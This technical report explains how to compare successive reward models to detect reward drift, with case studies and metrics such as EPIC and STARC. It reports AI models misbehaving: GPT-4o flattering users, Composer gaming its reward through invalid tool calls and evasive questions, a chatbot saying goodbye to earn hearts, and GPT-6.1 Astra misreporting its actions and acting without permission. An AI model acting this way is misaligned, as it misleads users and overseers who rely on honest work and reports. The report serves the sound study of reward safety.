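# Comparing successive reward models to detect changes in what an AI lab rewards

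## What does a reward model reward, and what counts as drift?

A reward model scores responses to prompts, and AI labs use these scores to train language models by reinforcement learning. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. Labs replace their reward models between releases. Each replacement can change what the next language model learns to do, intentionally or not, and comparing the old reward model with the new one is one way to find out whether it did.

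Most public evidence comes from open-weight reward models, which anyone can download and run, and from two reports in which OpenAI traced odd behaviour in its own products to what it had rewarded. Outsiders know little about what the largest labs see when they compare versions of their private reward models.

### From preference pairs to scores

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label for the better one. Usually a language model writes both responses and a person chooses between them. Lambert's textbook chapter *Reward Modeling* describes the standard method for turning these choices into a scoring function. Developers take a language model, add a small layer that converts its final internal state into a single number, and train it until the numbers predict the choices.

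The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and it maps a difference of zero to 0.5, an even chance. Suppose a user asks how to descale a kettle, and the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that about 82 labellers in 100 would choose A. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. If the labeller chose A, the loss is 0.20 and training changes the scores only slightly. If the labeller chose B, the loss is 1.70, and training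 pushes A's score down and B's up more than four times as strongly.

Adding 10 to both scores gives 12.0 and 10.5. The difference is still 1.5, so the prediction is still 82% and the loss is the same. The two sets of scores therefore fit the data equally well. The added amount, c(x), can differ between prompts as long as it is the same for every response to a given prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by such a term, and shows that equivalent functions predict the same preferences.

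They also show that equivalent functions produce the same trained policy, which matters more here. In the usual set-up, training maximises the average score minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from a reference model, normally the policy's own starting point. The best possible policy under that objective is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding c(x) to every score multiplies the top of the fraction by exp(c(x)/β) for every response, and multiplies Z(x) by the same factor, so it cancels. In the kettle example, with β at 1 and a reference model that is equally likely to write A or B, the best policy favours A by about 4.5 to 1, and it does so whether the scores are 2.0 and 0.5 or 12.0 and 10.5.

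The differences between a reward model's scores for responses to the same prompt show what it rewards. A new model whose scores run three points higher than its predecessor's on every medical question may therefore reward exactly what the old one did. Two versions can also have identical average scores but rank the responses quite differently. Absolute scores do matter if a lab also uses them as a cut-off, for example to discard weak training examples. Putting the score differences from two versions on a common scale is a separate problem.

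The formula also assumes that one number per response can account for all of people's choices, which need not be true. Suppose labellers choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each time by 70 to 30. No three scores can reproduce these preferences, and the best fit depends on which responses appear in the data. If B is by far the most common, most pairs compare B with one of the others, and the fitted scores rank the responses A, B, C. If a later policy writes mostly C, the same labellers' choices produce the ranking B, C, A, which reverses the order of two of the three pairs. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that when preferences do not fit Bradley–Terry exactly, the best-fitting reward model depends on how the responses were sampled. A lab's new reward model can therefore reward different things even if the labellers and their instructions stay the same.

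### What else supplies reward in 2026

Learned scores of this kind are now one of several sources of reward. "Reward signal" is the broader term for anything that supplies reward in training.

Labs often skip the reward model when a program can check the answer, either by running code against tests or by comparing a result with a known solution. The developers of Mellum 2, a language model, used only prompts that allow such a check for reinforcement learning. They trained no reward model because its noise "could dominate the gradient signal" (*Mellum2 Technical Report*, 2026). For open-ended tasks, the newer method is a grader, a language model prompted to score responses, usually against a written rubric. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) write the rubric reward as a weighted sum of the grader's scores on each criterion. Some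 weights can be negative, so that a response loses reward for a fault, as in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A rubric is more transparent than a bare score, but Shan and Shao point out that its wording and even its formatting can change the grader's scores.

Classic reward models are still in use. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, combines the downloadable Skywork reward model with a length penalty. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), by contrast, describes a system with no separate scoring model. Simple rules score the tasks that are easy to check, and the policy itself grades the rest using rubrics. Training improves the policy's judging along with its writing. This makes versions harder to compare, because every update to the policy also updates the grader.

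Users supply reward too, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and most large systems combine several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the things OpenAI tries to reward, and attributes the finished model's behaviour to the set of signals and their relative weights. Changing the weights alone can reverse a preference. Suppose one answer scores 2.0 for correctness and 0 for user approval, and another scores 1.0 and 1.5. With approval at half weight, the first answer wins by 2.0 to 1.75. At full weight, the second wins by 2.5 to 2.0, though neither answer's component scores have changed. Adding a signal can also give the model an easy way to earn reward without doing the intended work. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how developers run this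 kind of training, cites a case from Sun and Kazakov, who rewarded a model for including retrieved facts in its answers. The model could earn the reward by searching once, copying an entry and stopping.

Developers also choose which reward signal applies to which prompts. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) kept mathematics out of the stage that used its reward model because rule-based checks were more reliable there. When mathematics was included, results on a mathematics competition test dropped by 2%. Comparing only the reward models' weights can therefore miss a change in the blend of reward signals or in which prompts the model scores.

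### Why labs replace a version

In production, teams keep updating the preference data, the safety policies and the reward models, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), although diagrams of the method tend to show reward modelling as a step that happens once. One reason to update a reward model is new preference data. Another is a new base model. Developers often build the reward model from the same fine-tuned language model that the policy starts from, so a new generation of one tends to bring a new generation of the other. A lab may also rewrite its rules for how the model should behave (OpenAI's public set is the Model Spec), in which case labels made under the old rules train the reward model to reward the wrong behaviour.

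A less obvious reason is that training moves the policy's outputs away from the text the reward model was trained on. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied the usual remedy, which is to collect new preference pairs from the latest policy, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. They ran four rounds with open models that are tiny by 2026 standards, and used a much larger reward model in place of human labellers. Over the rounds, the reward models came closer to the larger model's preferences, and the policies exploited their errors less. Gains shrank after three rounds, and a little exploitation remained after the fourth. Pooling the pairs from every round worked far better than the alternatives. The reward models were meant to change from round to round even though the source of the labels stayed the same, so a lab that found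 no difference at all between versions would have reason to worry.

Retraining can also make things worse. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), a study of image generators, the researchers retrained a judge at the start of each of five training rounds, using labels the judge itself had produced. The judge's agreement with an outside panel recovered briefly after each retraining, but the peak fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over the five rounds.

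A lab may change the model behind a grader without changing the rubric. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) gives an idea of how much that can matter, though in peer review rather than training. When told that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of a small set of papers and the newer Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. Nineteen papers went from accept to reject and none went the other way. The gap between the versions stayed at 43 percentage points or more under other wordings and with a different system prompt. Part of the gap could come from the newer version scoring everything lower. A grader that takes two points off every response still ranks the responses to a prompt in the same order, so the policy would learn the same thing. But when the reward is only pass or fail, a stricter grader fails some responses that used to pass and still passes others, which changes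 what the policy learns. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), on safety judges as a source of reward, calls for validating the judge again whenever its version changes.

### What counts as drift

Reward drift occurs when a new version changes which responses are rewarded over others, whether or not the change is intended. The clearest sign is a flip, a preference pair on which the old and new versions score different responses higher. Drift can also build up without a flip, for example when the advantage of longer answers grows relative to everything else the model rewards. Changing the weights in a blend of signals can also cause drift, even if every reward model in the blend is unchanged. Adding the same amount c(x) to the score of every response to a prompt x is not drift, because it does not change the differences between their scores.

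People also use "drift" for problems in which the reward does not change, such as a fixed reward model becoming less accurate on unfamiliar text. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, Pikus, LeVine and colleagues (2023) inserted, deleted and replaced random words in prompts and in summaries. A fixed reward model's accuracy fell in both cases, and fell further when the summaries were altered. Random edits are a crude imitation of real change, but Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, also report weak performance on new domains, difficulty levels and formats. The decline is not inevitable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a judge on answers from four other models and then froze it. Over 100 steps of training a new policy, the judge's average reward stayed within 0.04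 to 0.06 of the true accuracy, always on the cautious side.

The other problem is a policy that learns to exploit a fixed reward model's errors. Its score keeps rising, while quality as judged by people improves for a time and then often falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) calls this overoptimisation. Policies can exploit automatic checks too. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes reward rising as correctness falls, because the policy produces more and more of the wrong answers that the check accepts.

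Rescoring a fixed set of old responses separates these cases from drift. If the reward model hasn't changed, it will rank the responses in the same order, even if it now copes badly with new text or the policy has learned to game it. A different order means that the reward model itself has changed, which is drift. A lab that catches its policy gaming the reward model will probably retrain the reward model, though, and retraining produces drift.

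Some of that drift is intended, such as a lower reward for flattery after a lab rewrites its rules. Some is unintended. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI found it had been rewarding goblin metaphors. Some is random variation, since two reward models trained on the same pairs with different random seeds will score some responses differently. Developers use this variation by training several models and treating disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. Training the new version several times can also help a lab isolate the random part of the drift. If a flip appears in every copy, it is probably not due to chance.

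Scores alone cannot separate intended changes from unintended ones, however many scores there are. Suppose the new version ranks a short answer above a long one where the old version did the reverse. The lab may have set out to correct a bias towards length, or the new labellers may have been in a hurry and skimmed the long answers. Either cause can produce the same scores, and both can be present in a single retraining. To tell them apart, we need to know what the lab intended to change before it trained the new version.

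## Has a lab's reward changed without the lab meaning it to?

OpenAI has reported two cases in which it rewarded something by accident. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, caused the model to flatter users. From November 2025, a series of newer models mentioned goblins more and more often. OpenAI did not publish the reward models, their scores or the training data, so nobody outside the company can rerun its analysis.

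### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o during its first year in ChatGPT. OpenAI often tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates it before launch. The April update included changes to how the model used user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of these changes added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

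Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, which is good evidence that the company did not intend to increase it.

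Changes that look harmless individually can add up. Suppose the old mix of signals scored a frank answer 1.0 above a flattering one, and each of three changes takes 0.4 off that lead. The frank answer still wins by 0.6 after any one change, but the flattering answer wins by 0.2 after all three. OpenAI gave no such figures, and called its explanation an early assessment.

Meta has published figures for a similar change, which it made on purpose. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would mark a response with a heart, called a Love reaction. They then trained three versions of a chatbot. In all three, the reward models for helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3, while the Love reward model had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. At 0.3, helpfulness makes up about 54% of the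 total weight instead of 70%, although its own weight is still 0.7.

| Weight on the Love signal | Love reactions from users | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes were a way of earning hearts, since users tend to leave one as they end a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. Both versions trained on the new signal also asked about half as many follow-up questions. When a user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight on that signal sometimes said goodbye turn after turn.

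Han and colleagues also found that the new reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. Filtering its training data barely helped, so they left the bias in and relied on the safety reward model to counteract it. OpenAI's primary signal seems to have counteracted sycophancy in the same way. A later change to how much each reward signal counts can bring such a bias back.

### Why the checks missed it

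OpenAI ran several kinds of check before the launch. Its offline evaluations used fixed sets of prompts to test mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour, but none of the launch evaluations tracked sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

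The OpenAI safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly tested for harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those results more to track overall progress than to block a launch. A model that flattered well-meaning users could pass all of these tests.

In the A/B test, the small share of users who received the new model seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down among their measures, and training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up, so a good result was likely whether or not the answers were better. A live test adds little independent evidence when it counts the same reaction that training rewarded. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, for example, the Love reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions in live tests.

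The only warning sign came from expert testers, OpenAI staff who know the Model Spec well and spend time talking to each new model. Some said the update "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against its favourable numbers and launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

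The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as expected, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

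### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI said that it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality would be able to block a release, even if the only evidence was a rough measure or a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to:

- add sycophancy tests to the launch process
- give more weight to hands-on testing
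- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests
- try some updates on volunteers first
- test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

Nearly all of these measures apply to the finished model. In the shorter statement, OpenAI did promise to revise how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily. But neither document commits the company to comparing old and new rewards before it trains a model on them.

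Some evidence suggests that a model's behaviour can now stop its launch. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dropped a model due for release in October 2026. The model was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI's safety overview for the earlier GPT-6 Astra also describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use.

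GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in one respect by becoming less lazy. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within the scope of a task. A mix of signals that gave more weight to persistence could produce this pattern, but Pearl does not report a cause.

### The goblins

The second case began after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for the check to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

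Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found them concentrated in one of the personalities that ChatGPT let users choose. This personality, called Nerdy, had a system prompt asking for playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

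The playful prompt could account for part of that gap. To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses that the model had written during reinforcement learning. Codex compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither word. One reward signal stood out because it tended to give higher scores to the responses containing either word. OpenAI had designed that signal to encourage the Nerdy personality.

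The creature responses had the advantage, whether large or tiny, in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI did not publish the size of the advantage or how often a response with a goblin beat one without it. The comparison also doesn't show whether the words themselves earned the reward, because responses with goblins in them were probably more playful in other ways too, and OpenAI wanted the signal to reward playfulness.

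### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned goblins without that prompt. OpenAI found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt, though the rate without it started much lower.

In October 2026, Zhao, Wu and colleagues tested how far such habits spread. *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, their paper, reports that this depended on the system prompt used in training. They trained two small open models on four habits, including mentioning goblins, under 15 different system prompts, which made 120 trained models in all. A habit spread further when the training prompt left the model in an internal state close to its usual one. A goblin habit learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while habits learned under some more unusual prompts mostly did not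 spread. The correlation between distance from the usual state and how confined the habit remained was 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

Most of these experiments trained models on example responses, whereas the Nerdy signal worked through reinforcement learning. The experiments still make OpenAI's explanation more plausible, because they show that a habit trained under one prompt can appear under other prompts without being rewarded there.

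OpenAI described a second route, through its training data. Labs often fine-tune a model on responses from the previous one. Some of the playful responses that earned a high reward mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often, and some of those responses ended up in the fine-tuning data. The next model then started out with the habit. In the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

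Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the two routes can reinforce each other. They measured how confined a habit was to its training prompt by subtracting its average rate under other prompts from its rate under that prompt. For goblins, the gap was 63.5 percentage points, but it was only 4.8 when they trained the model on goblins with no special prompt before training it under a specific one. If a model has already picked up goblins from general fine-tuning data, the habit may therefore be less confined to the Nerdy prompt after later Nerdy training, although nobody has shown this for OpenAI's models.

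Removing a flawed reward does not undo what earlier models learned from it or correct the data they have already produced. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. Employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, the instruction was never to mention such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

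### Could a comparison before training have caught them?

OpenAI has not published the scores needed to answer this, so any answer is inference. The GPT-4o problem lay in the mixture of signals and the goblin problem came from a flaw in one signal, so they need different comparisons.

For GPT-4o, OpenAI could have scored pairs of frank and flattering answers to the same prompts with both the complete old mix of reward signals and the new one. If flattery had gained enough, the flattering answer would have started to outscore the frank one in some pairs. Comparing only the old and new versions of the primary signal might have missed the change, because OpenAI's explanation is that this signal lost influence. Once the total scores differ, a lab can break the difference down by signal to see which one caused it.

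This check would have needed someone to include flattering answers in the test, or at least to read the pairs whose ranking flipped. It could also have understated the problem, because the changes to memory and training data may have made the model more sycophantic without altering any reward, and rescoring old answers would not detect that.

To catch the goblins, the test prompts would have had to include the Nerdy system prompt, since the signal applied nowhere else. OpenAI could have collected an earlier model's responses under that prompt and run the comparison it later ran in the audit, between responses with and without the creature words. But nobody had a reason to look for goblins. A broader search could test every common word and list those associated with the largest rise in reward on the same task. Some words would make the list by chance, so the lab would need to check them on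 fresh responses. Counterfactual probes, which change only the creature in an answer, could then show whether the word itself raised the reward.

Even then, a reviewer might have seen "goblin" on the list and approved it, because a goblin metaphor suits a playful, nerdy persona. The problem was how often the model used the metaphor and how far it spread, which can't be seen by comparing rewards.

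### Reports from other labs

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has described two flaws in the reward for its model Composer. Cursor trains Composer on its users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that Cursor originally threw out training examples in which Composer had made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

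The second flaw involved the part of the reward that depended on Composer's edits to users' code. Composer could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of attempting a risky edit. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never shifted back to favouring edits, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Jackson and colleagues noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward.

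Both flaws were already in the reward when Composer learned to exploit them, so neither was reward drift. Tracking the model's behaviour exposed the problem with edits.

A reward can also change because the scorer receives input it should not. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error, disclosed by Anthropic, that exposed the reward function to about 8% of chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The error went unnoticed across several Claude models.

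## How can the scores of two versions be compared?

Anyone who can run two versions of a reward model can have both score the same responses to the same prompts, but the raw scores are a poor guide to what has changed. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open-weight reward models score every possible one-token answer to a single question. Two were successive releases of the same Skywork model. The mean score was −30.4 with a variance of 12.0 for the first release, and −9.3 with a variance of 1.0 for the second.

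The 21-point rise in the mean is not meaningful by itself, because only the differences between scores matter. The narrower spread may matter. If the scores are taken literally, a gap of one standard deviation in the first release (3.5 points) predicts that 97% of labellers would choose the higher-scoring answer, while a gap of one standard deviation in the second release (1.0 points) predicts 73%. From the means and variances alone, we can't tell whether the second release ranks the tokens the same way with less confidence or ranks them quite differently.

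### Agreement, tau and correlation

Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of responses to the same prompt that both versions put in the same order. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share that flipped. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. When there are no ties, tau is twice the agreement minus one, so the two measures carry the same information.

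Correlation also depends on how far apart the scores are. Adding a constant to all of a version's scores, or multiplying them by a positive constant, doesn't change Pearson's ρ, the usual kind of correlation. To use it across prompts, we first centre the scores by subtracting each version's average score for a prompt from all its scores for that prompt.

Suppose two versions score four responses to one prompt as follows.

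| Response | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 30 |
| B | 1 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 20 |
| D | −3 | −60 |

Both sets of scores already average zero. Multiplying each response's old score by its new score and adding the products gives 60 + 10 + 0 + 180 = 250. The squared scores add up to 14 for the old version and 5,000 for the new one, so ρ = 250 / √(14 × 5,000) = 0.94. The versions agree on the order of five of the six pairs, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. B and C have swapped places even though the correlation is close to 1.

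Response D contributes 180 of the 250, so it accounts for most of the correlation. Without D, ρ falls to 0.5. A high correlation may therefore reflect little more than both versions giving a terrible answer a very low score, which is a problem if the policy rarely writes such answers.

Correlation can also reveal drift when the ranking hasn't changed. If the old scores are 3, 2, 1 and 0 and the new ones are 100, 2, 1 and 0, tau is a perfect 1 but ρ is 0.78. The new version gives the top response a far bigger advantage, and training on it may push a policy much harder toward that kind of response, so it makes sense to report both measures.

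Some flips matter more than others. In the table, the standard deviations are 1.87 for the old scores and 35.4 for the new ones. The old version puts B above C by about half a standard deviation, and the new version puts C above B by about a quarter of one. A simple count gives this flip the same weight as any other. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, trained a reward model with a penalty that grows with the true difference in quality between responses the model ranks in the wrong order. If the correct scores are 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two is penalized more than swapping the last two. A comparison of versions could similarly weight each flip by the gap between the two old scores.

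Skipping the centring can make the result badly wrong. Suppose the old version scores two answers about tax at 10 and 9 and two poems at 0 and −1, while the new version scores them at 9 and 10, and at −1 and 0. The new version reverses the order within each pair, yet the correlation across the four raw scores is 0.98, because both versions score answers about tax higher than poems. After centring, it is −1. The raw correlation can also be too low, because it falls if a new version adds a different amount to the scores for each prompt, even though that version rewards exactly what the old one did.

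Even with centred scores, prompts with widely spread scores dominate a correlation calculated over all prompts together. Averaging a separate correlation for each prompt avoids this, but gives every prompt equal weight, including those where the responses are about equally good and the score differences are mostly noise.

### EPIC, DARD and STARC

Researchers have studied the same problem for robots and simulated agents, which collect reward over many steps. The traditional approach is to train an agent on each reward function and compare how the agents behave. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, show how this can mislead. In their example, a user prefers place A to B and B to C, but the learned reward function ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as it should, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst of the three.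 Training an agent also takes a lot of computation, and a poor result may come from the training rather than the reward function.

Gleave and colleagues proposed comparing the reward functions directly, using a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). Let R(s, a, s′) be the reward for taking action a in state s and ending up in state s′. EPIC treats two reward functions as equivalent if

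R_B(s, a, s′) = λR_A(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where λ is any positive number, γ is the discount that makes later rewards count for less, and Φ is any bounded function of the state. The terms with Φ, known as potential shaping, pay the agent for entering a promising state and charge it for leaving. Over a long run the payments and charges cancel, except for an amount that depends on the starting state, so the best policy stays the same.

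EPIC takes two steps. The first removes any shaping by adding and subtracting average rewards, calculated over randomly drawn states and actions. The second correlates what is left over a sample of transitions, the moves from one state to the next, and turns the correlation into the Pearson distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 when the correlation is perfect, about 0.71 when there is no correlation, and 1 when the reward functions are exact opposites. It is 0.17 for the four responses in the table.

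EPIC also obeys the triangle inequality. If each of three replacements moves the reward by 0.1, the last version is at most 0.3 from the first, provided every comparison uses the same sample. The distance could be as large as 0.3, so a lab that compares only consecutive versions can miss slow drift. Also comparing each new version with a fixed older one would reveal it.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) identifies a weakness in the first step. Randomly drawn states can form impossible moves, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward function was not trained on such moves, so its output for them may be meaningless. The paper's alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the environment to draw next states that could plausibly occur. Like EPIC, it is designed to ignore changes in shaping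 and scale.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) presents a family of distances between reward functions, called Standardised Reward Comparison. These distances treat two reward functions as equivalent exactly when they rank all possible policies in the same order in a given environment. Equivalent functions can therefore also differ in how they divide reward among an action's possible outcomes, as long as the action's expected reward is the same. For example, a reward of 10 for heads and 0 for tails on a fair coin toss is equivalent to a reward of 5 for either.

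The main appeal of these distances is that some of them limit regret, which here means the reward, measured by the old function, that an agent loses by following the new one. For the best policies under each function, Gleave and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ 16 K ‖R_A‖ D / (1 − γ).

Here ‖R_A‖ is the overall size of the old rewards, and K is the largest ratio of how often either of the best policies makes a transition to how often that transition appears in the sample. The bound does not apply if the sample leaves out a transition that either policy makes.

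The bound can be very loose. If the four responses are the only options and have equal weight, a policy that always picks the same response produces it four times as often as it appears in the sample, so K is 4. With a root-mean-square size of 1.87, a distance of 0.17 and no later steps, the bound is about 20 points. The old scores span only 5 points, and the true regret is zero because A scores highest in both versions. The theorem guarantees that regret approaches zero as the distance does, but at moderate distances the bound may be too loose to be useful.

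Skalse and colleagues object to measuring the loss against the overall size of the rewards, which can be large even when every policy earns almost the same amount. Their bound uses the gap in reward between the best and worst policies, and it covers any switch to a policy that the new reward function scores at least as high, including partial improvements. They also prove a lower bound: when the STARC distance is large, at least one such switch loses a substantial share of that gap under the old function. EPIC has no such lower bound, and Wulfe and colleagues proved no regret bound for DARD.

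STARC also did better in tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation between distance and actual regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable version of STARC. Estimates in larger environments can be noisy. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated STARC distance between a reward function and a shaped copy of itself was 0.90, when the true distance was zero. The estimated distance to a random reward function was 1.38, so the shaped copy still ranked as closer.

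### When a whole response counts as one action

Much of this machinery is unnecessary for an ordinary reward model. Theorists often treat reinforcement learning from human feedback as a contextual bandit, as in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024). The policy gives one complete response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends.

With no later steps, shaping adds only an amount that depends on the prompt, which is the c(x) that centring removes. The prompt and response together fix the outcome, so there is no reward to move between outcomes and no impossible transition to avoid. Skalse and colleagues point out that, for one-off choices, two sets of scores give the same preferences between all possible mixtures of the options only if one set is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. EPIC, DARD and STARC therefore reduce to centring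 the scores within each prompt, ignoring a single overall scale factor, and measuring the correlation.

The scale factor between the two versions has to be the same for every prompt. Suppose the new version doubles every score gap on medical questions and halves every gap on poems. The ranking of responses to each prompt stays the same, and the correlation within each prompt stays at 1. But a policy change that improves medical answers and worsens poems could now raise the average score when it would have lowered it under the old version. A correlation over all the centred scores together can detect this difference, but an average of the per-prompt correlations cannot.

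Gleave and colleagues tested a simpler method that correlates the total reward from whole runs without first removing shaping. In a task where an agent moves along a line, this method gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent reward functions, while EPIC gave a distance of less than 0.001. This happened because the runs began in different places, and the shaping term for the starting state does not cancel. A language model's episodes start from prompts, so comparing raw scores across prompts has the same problem.

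Liu and colleagues describe process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning separately. Shaping matters for these models because one version may reward progress as it happens and another only at the end. If both versions' totals rank complete responses the same way, a step-by-step comparison can show drift that would not change which policy is best.

### Which prompts and responses to use

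A comparison covers only the responses in the sample. To show why this is dangerous, Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage for a maze in which an agent must go around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where its reward is higher than at the goal. They measured Mirage's distance from the true reward on three samples of movement.

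| Source of the sample | Distance between Mirage and the true reward |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.017 |
| An expert heading for the goal | 0.00005 |
| A mixture of both | 0.397 |

When distance was measured on random actions, Mirage looked closer to the true reward than a reward function learned by regression, which had a distance of 0.036. But agents trained on the learned function scored −5.5 on the true reward, almost as well as agents trained on that reward directly, while those trained on Mirage scored −30.4. For a language model, the equivalent would be an unusual kind of response, perhaps a page of extravagant praise, that the new reward model scores above everything else but that might not appear in a sample of the old policy's answers.

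Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that training on either of two reward functions produces nearly the same policy if the functions differ only on responses the starting policy is very unlikely to write. Disagreements about responses that score below the policy's starting average also tend to matter little, because training generally makes those responses less likely whatever their exact scores. These results suggest giving the most weight to the starting policy's own responses when comparing two versions.

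However, the guarantee weakens as training goes on. For it to cover a longer run, the responses must be rarer at the start, and the threshold falls exponentially with the length of the run. A long run might therefore find a mirage that a short run may never reach. The proof is also for a simplified policy answering a single prompt. Shang and colleagues adjusted the usual accuracy score for how harmful each error was. The adjusted score usually predicted the results of training better, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

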